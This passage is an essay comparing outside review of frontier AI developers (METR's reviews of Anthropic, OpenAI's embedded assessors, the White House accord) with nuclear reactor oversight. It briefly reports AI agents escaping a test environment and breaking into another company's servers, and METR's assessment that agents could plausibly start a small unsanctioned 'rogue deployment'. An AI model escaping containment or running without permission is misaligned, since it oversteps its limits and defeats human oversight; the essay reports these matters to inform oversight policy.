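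In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A warning threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare, but METR published the review 113 days after 15 July, and the models were helping to build their successors in the meantime.

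### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, describes the wider investigation. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

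The evidence that remains is fairly weak by itself. Much of it is a composite score from many tests, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa notes that a different assumption about how task difficulty varies could put the figure between 1.1 and 2.9, and that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase in pace by October. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing most of the increase to AI, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledged.

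Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because the danger under review was that AI research might speed up too much, and publishing the details could add to it. But keeping those details secret also helps a company stay ahead of its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

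The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but the reviewers had seen little confidential material beyond the internal report. The public learned much more from the November assessment, including that Anthropic's private estimate was less certain than its public one, even though much of the evidence was missing.

The closest Anthropic came to a public reply was a post on X by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy. In the post, which the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing the same week that it "may imminently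 meet" the threshold. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed it.

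## What AI developers must publish about outside reviews

The threshold that Anthropic's July models may have crossed also affects whether the company's risk reports need outside review. Its policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is past that threshold. In August it concluded that none was, so that month's report did not need a full external review unless Anthropic's trustees asked for one.

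### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, sets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, and it must be "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, one year brings two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy's February version, called this "a very high bar".

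A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee who runs the policy) and the company's trustees can each decide that a report meets this definition. At least 200 employees see the full version and could object if the public version left out too much.

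Both conditions have weaknesses. The first depends on Anthropic's estimate of how much AI is speeding up its research, which is one of the main things a reviewer would check. If the estimate is too low, the company will also wrongly conclude that nobody needs to review it. Under the second, even a report on an extremely dangerous model needs no review if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it. Outside review under the policy is partly a substitute for publishing the evidence, whereas the nuclear committee must review a new power reactor however much the applicant discloses.

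The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board, can partly make up for this. In version 3.2, on 29 April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request a review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust can make the company get a second opinion, but the review may be private, so the Trust cannot guarantee that anyone outside will read it.

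### What the reviewer may see and publish

Anthropic picks the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. Reviewers must know the subject, have no financial interest in the company, and not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

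The reviewers receive nearly all of the report, but not necessarily the evidence behind it. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but does not promise access to models, training records or employees. METR has had more access because Anthropic chose to give it.

The reviewers assess the report's evidence and reasoning, whether the redactions are reasonable, and whether any redactions bear on a disagreement. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. They may criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. These terms are fairly generous, given that Anthropic wrote them itself. However, Anthropic kept a veto over METR's October review of misalignment, presumably because the policy had not required that review.

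Anthropic does not have to respond to a review or wait for one. The formal review can start after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the risk report and decided what to do about the models. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic says it may later require outside reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report.

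Anthropic can also change these requirements quickly. Its board approves amendments after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The April amendment strengthened outside review, but a later one could weaken it just as easily. Mowshowitz objected to the February version in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that "the central principle is trust" because the company can change the contents at any time. By comparison, only Congress can repeal the nuclear committee's publication duty.

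### Laws that require a mention

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use outsiders to assess it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to publish the evaluators' reports, so a company could comply by reporting that an evaluator had tested the model.

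The law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its SB 53 framework to publish every outside review, California could in principle enforce that promise. But Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy are not automatically enforceable. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

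The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it commit, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models and to give the available reports to the EU's AI Office. The public gets only a summary of the company's own report, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding.

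OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, let the company decide when a model needed outside evaluation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also a company policy, and Google can revise it without anyone's permission.

### METR's report on four companies

METR has tried to get around one part of this problem, a company's power to block a review's publication. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could release. METR used the approved facts in a public report that did not need the companies' approval.

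The report assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not yet make it very hard to shut down.

As a courtesy, METR showed the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, and it made minor corrections and additions in response. This resembles the nuclear committee's practice of letting an applicant check a draft for errors and commercial secrets. But a company could leave METR's exercise any time before approving the release of its information, and METR would not disclose that the company had left. A reactor company can avoid the committee's report only by withdrawing its application.

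This option could badly distort the published results of a larger exercise. Suppose ten companies take part and METR finds serious problems at three. If two of those three leave, the public will read about serious problems at one company in eight instead of three in ten. The overall picture would be much too favourable even if all eight results were accurate.

METR was open about the other compromises it made. It mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Its need for good relations with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. A careful reviewer might drop such claims anyway, but readers cannot tell how many METR would have kept if it had not needed the companies' future cooperation.

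### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's relations with outside reviewers became strained in the autumn of 2026. In July it had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems.

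On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

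Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company gave him no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

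Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have embarrassed it. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell how much of each account is true.

The effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals would discourage people from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR broke the rules has a good reason to avoid all of them. Reviewers often need employees to tell them what to ask about.

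Shanlai Lu's dissent over the NuScale reactor went very differently. He presented his case to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards before his managers at the NRC had ruled on it, and the agency later released the record. The cases are not closely matched, because Lu was using a formal procedure for dissent, but a large part of the difference is that he had such a procedure to use.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

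OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI models. The terms vary, and two of the organisations have described theirs in some detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, to assess whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

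That last restriction is the most serious, because an AI developer's most capable models are often ones it has not released. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one unreleased model. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving its developers, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it could not publish the result under these terms.

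Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

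Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions.

Critics complained that this fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen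 its relationships with the assessors over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish. The delay makes sense when a finding would show attackers how to get past a safeguard. It makes less sense when the finding is an error in a safety argument. METR's two-version review in May left such an error visible to readers.

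### Auditors under the White House accord

OpenAI presents these assessments as meeting its commitments under an accord it signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

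The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists this among five deadlines the White House published in early December. The companies should also have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five deadlines concerns publishing their findings.

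An auditor of this kind also answers a narrower question than METR does, because a company's controls could work as designed and still be too weak for its models.

### How the arrangements compare

The nuclear committee's terms below are for its reviews of new power reactors. The other two columns cover full external reviews under Anthropic's July 2026 policy and Transluce's pilot at OpenAI.

| | Nuclear committee | Anthropic | Transluce |
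|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An application for a permit or licence | A heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, or a request from the Trust | An agreement with OpenAI |
| Timing | Before the NRC issues the permit or licence | Starts within a week of the report going to the board and Trust; comments requested within 30 days | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | The application, the staff's evaluation and meetings with both sides, including closed sessions | The nearly complete risk report and some answers to questions | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
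| Publication | Required by law, except for classified parts | Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish; a review requested by the Trust may be private | Planned, but with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Reply | Customary | Not required | None promised |
| Final decision | The NRC's commissioners | Anthropic's executives, sometimes with the board and the Trust | OpenAI |
| Appointment | The commissioners appoint the members | Anthropic selects, with the Trust's approval | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
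| Pay | The government pays by the day | No fee specified | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |

The commissioners choose the nuclear committee's members, while Transluce's staff do not owe their jobs to OpenAI, so the committee is not clearly more independent in every row of the table. The larger differences arise when a company does not want a review. A reactor company cannot refuse one and still get a licence.

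### Whether reactors are a fair comparison

In 2023 Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal to borrow from nuclear oversight. They suggested that the most advanced AI projects might eventually need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, able to inspect systems and require audits. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and impossible to copy, but anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Copying is a serious problem for an inspection agency modelled on the nuclear one, but much less of a problem for a panel like the committee, whose experts read a safety argument and publish their opinion.

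Another weakness of the comparison is that the committee advises a regulator about a company, whereas an AI reviewer mostly advises the company about itself. NuScale needed the NRC's approval when it changed its reactor during the committee's review. Anthropic did not need anyone's approval to keep using its models while METR considered whether they had crossed a threshold. A law that copied only the committee's duty to publish would therefore probably affect AI developers less than the 1957 law affected reactor companies.

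The lack of a regulator makes publication more important. If the NRC's staff miss a problem and the committee catches it, the commissioners know about it even if the committee's letter stays secret, but when an AI developer keeps a review secret, there may be no public official who knows what it found. Legislators could also require companies to send the full review to a government agency, as the EU's code does with evaluators' reports. Anthropic recommends a stronger rule for the whole industry, under which third parties would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

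Speed is a more practical difficulty. Each of METR's reviews of the August report took about as long as the nuclear committee's review of an average combined licence. But a reactor doesn't run while the committee reviews it, whereas Anthropic's models were already in use during METR's reviews, and the company may publish its next risk report after only three months. Responding to the February policy, Mowshowitz worried that external reviews would come too late, and noted that companies were releasing models about every two months.

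Reviewers can save time by examining the company instead of each model. METR designed its four-company exercise this way so that it could be repeated periodically without waiting for a release. Embedded reviewers can also start before a risk report exists, much as the nuclear committee now starts work when the NRC accepts an application. When a model is only slightly different from its predecessor, reviewers can concentrate on the changes, as the committee did with the AP1000. Only a rule that made the company wait could guarantee that reviewers finish before a release, and that rule would be much more demanding than a duty to publish.

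A late review is still more useful for a model than for a finished reactor. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own computers, whereas rebuilding a reactor can take years. Doing so helps little if someone has already stolen the model or the developer has released its weights for anyone to download.

The hardest objection to answer is that some evidence about AI risk is dangerous to publish. The nuclear committee can usually explain a reactor's weakness without revealing how to build the reactor. But the most persuasive evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research may be a description of the research methods that worked.

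A publication duty could allow for this by letting the reviewer remove hazardous details but requiring it to publish whether it agreed with the company, how confident it was, and what kinds of evidence it had left out. METR did much of this in November, and Apollo has negotiated the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would know how much they couldn't check for themselves.

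Someone also has to decide what counts as hazardous. The nuclear law exempts only classified information from publication, and the government, not the reactor company, decides what is classified. In the AI arrangements, the developer usually makes or requests the redactions. An official with security clearance could settle disputes over particular passages. This might slow publication and would give the government some influence over the review, but a company would find it harder to withhold a trade secret by claiming it is hazardous.
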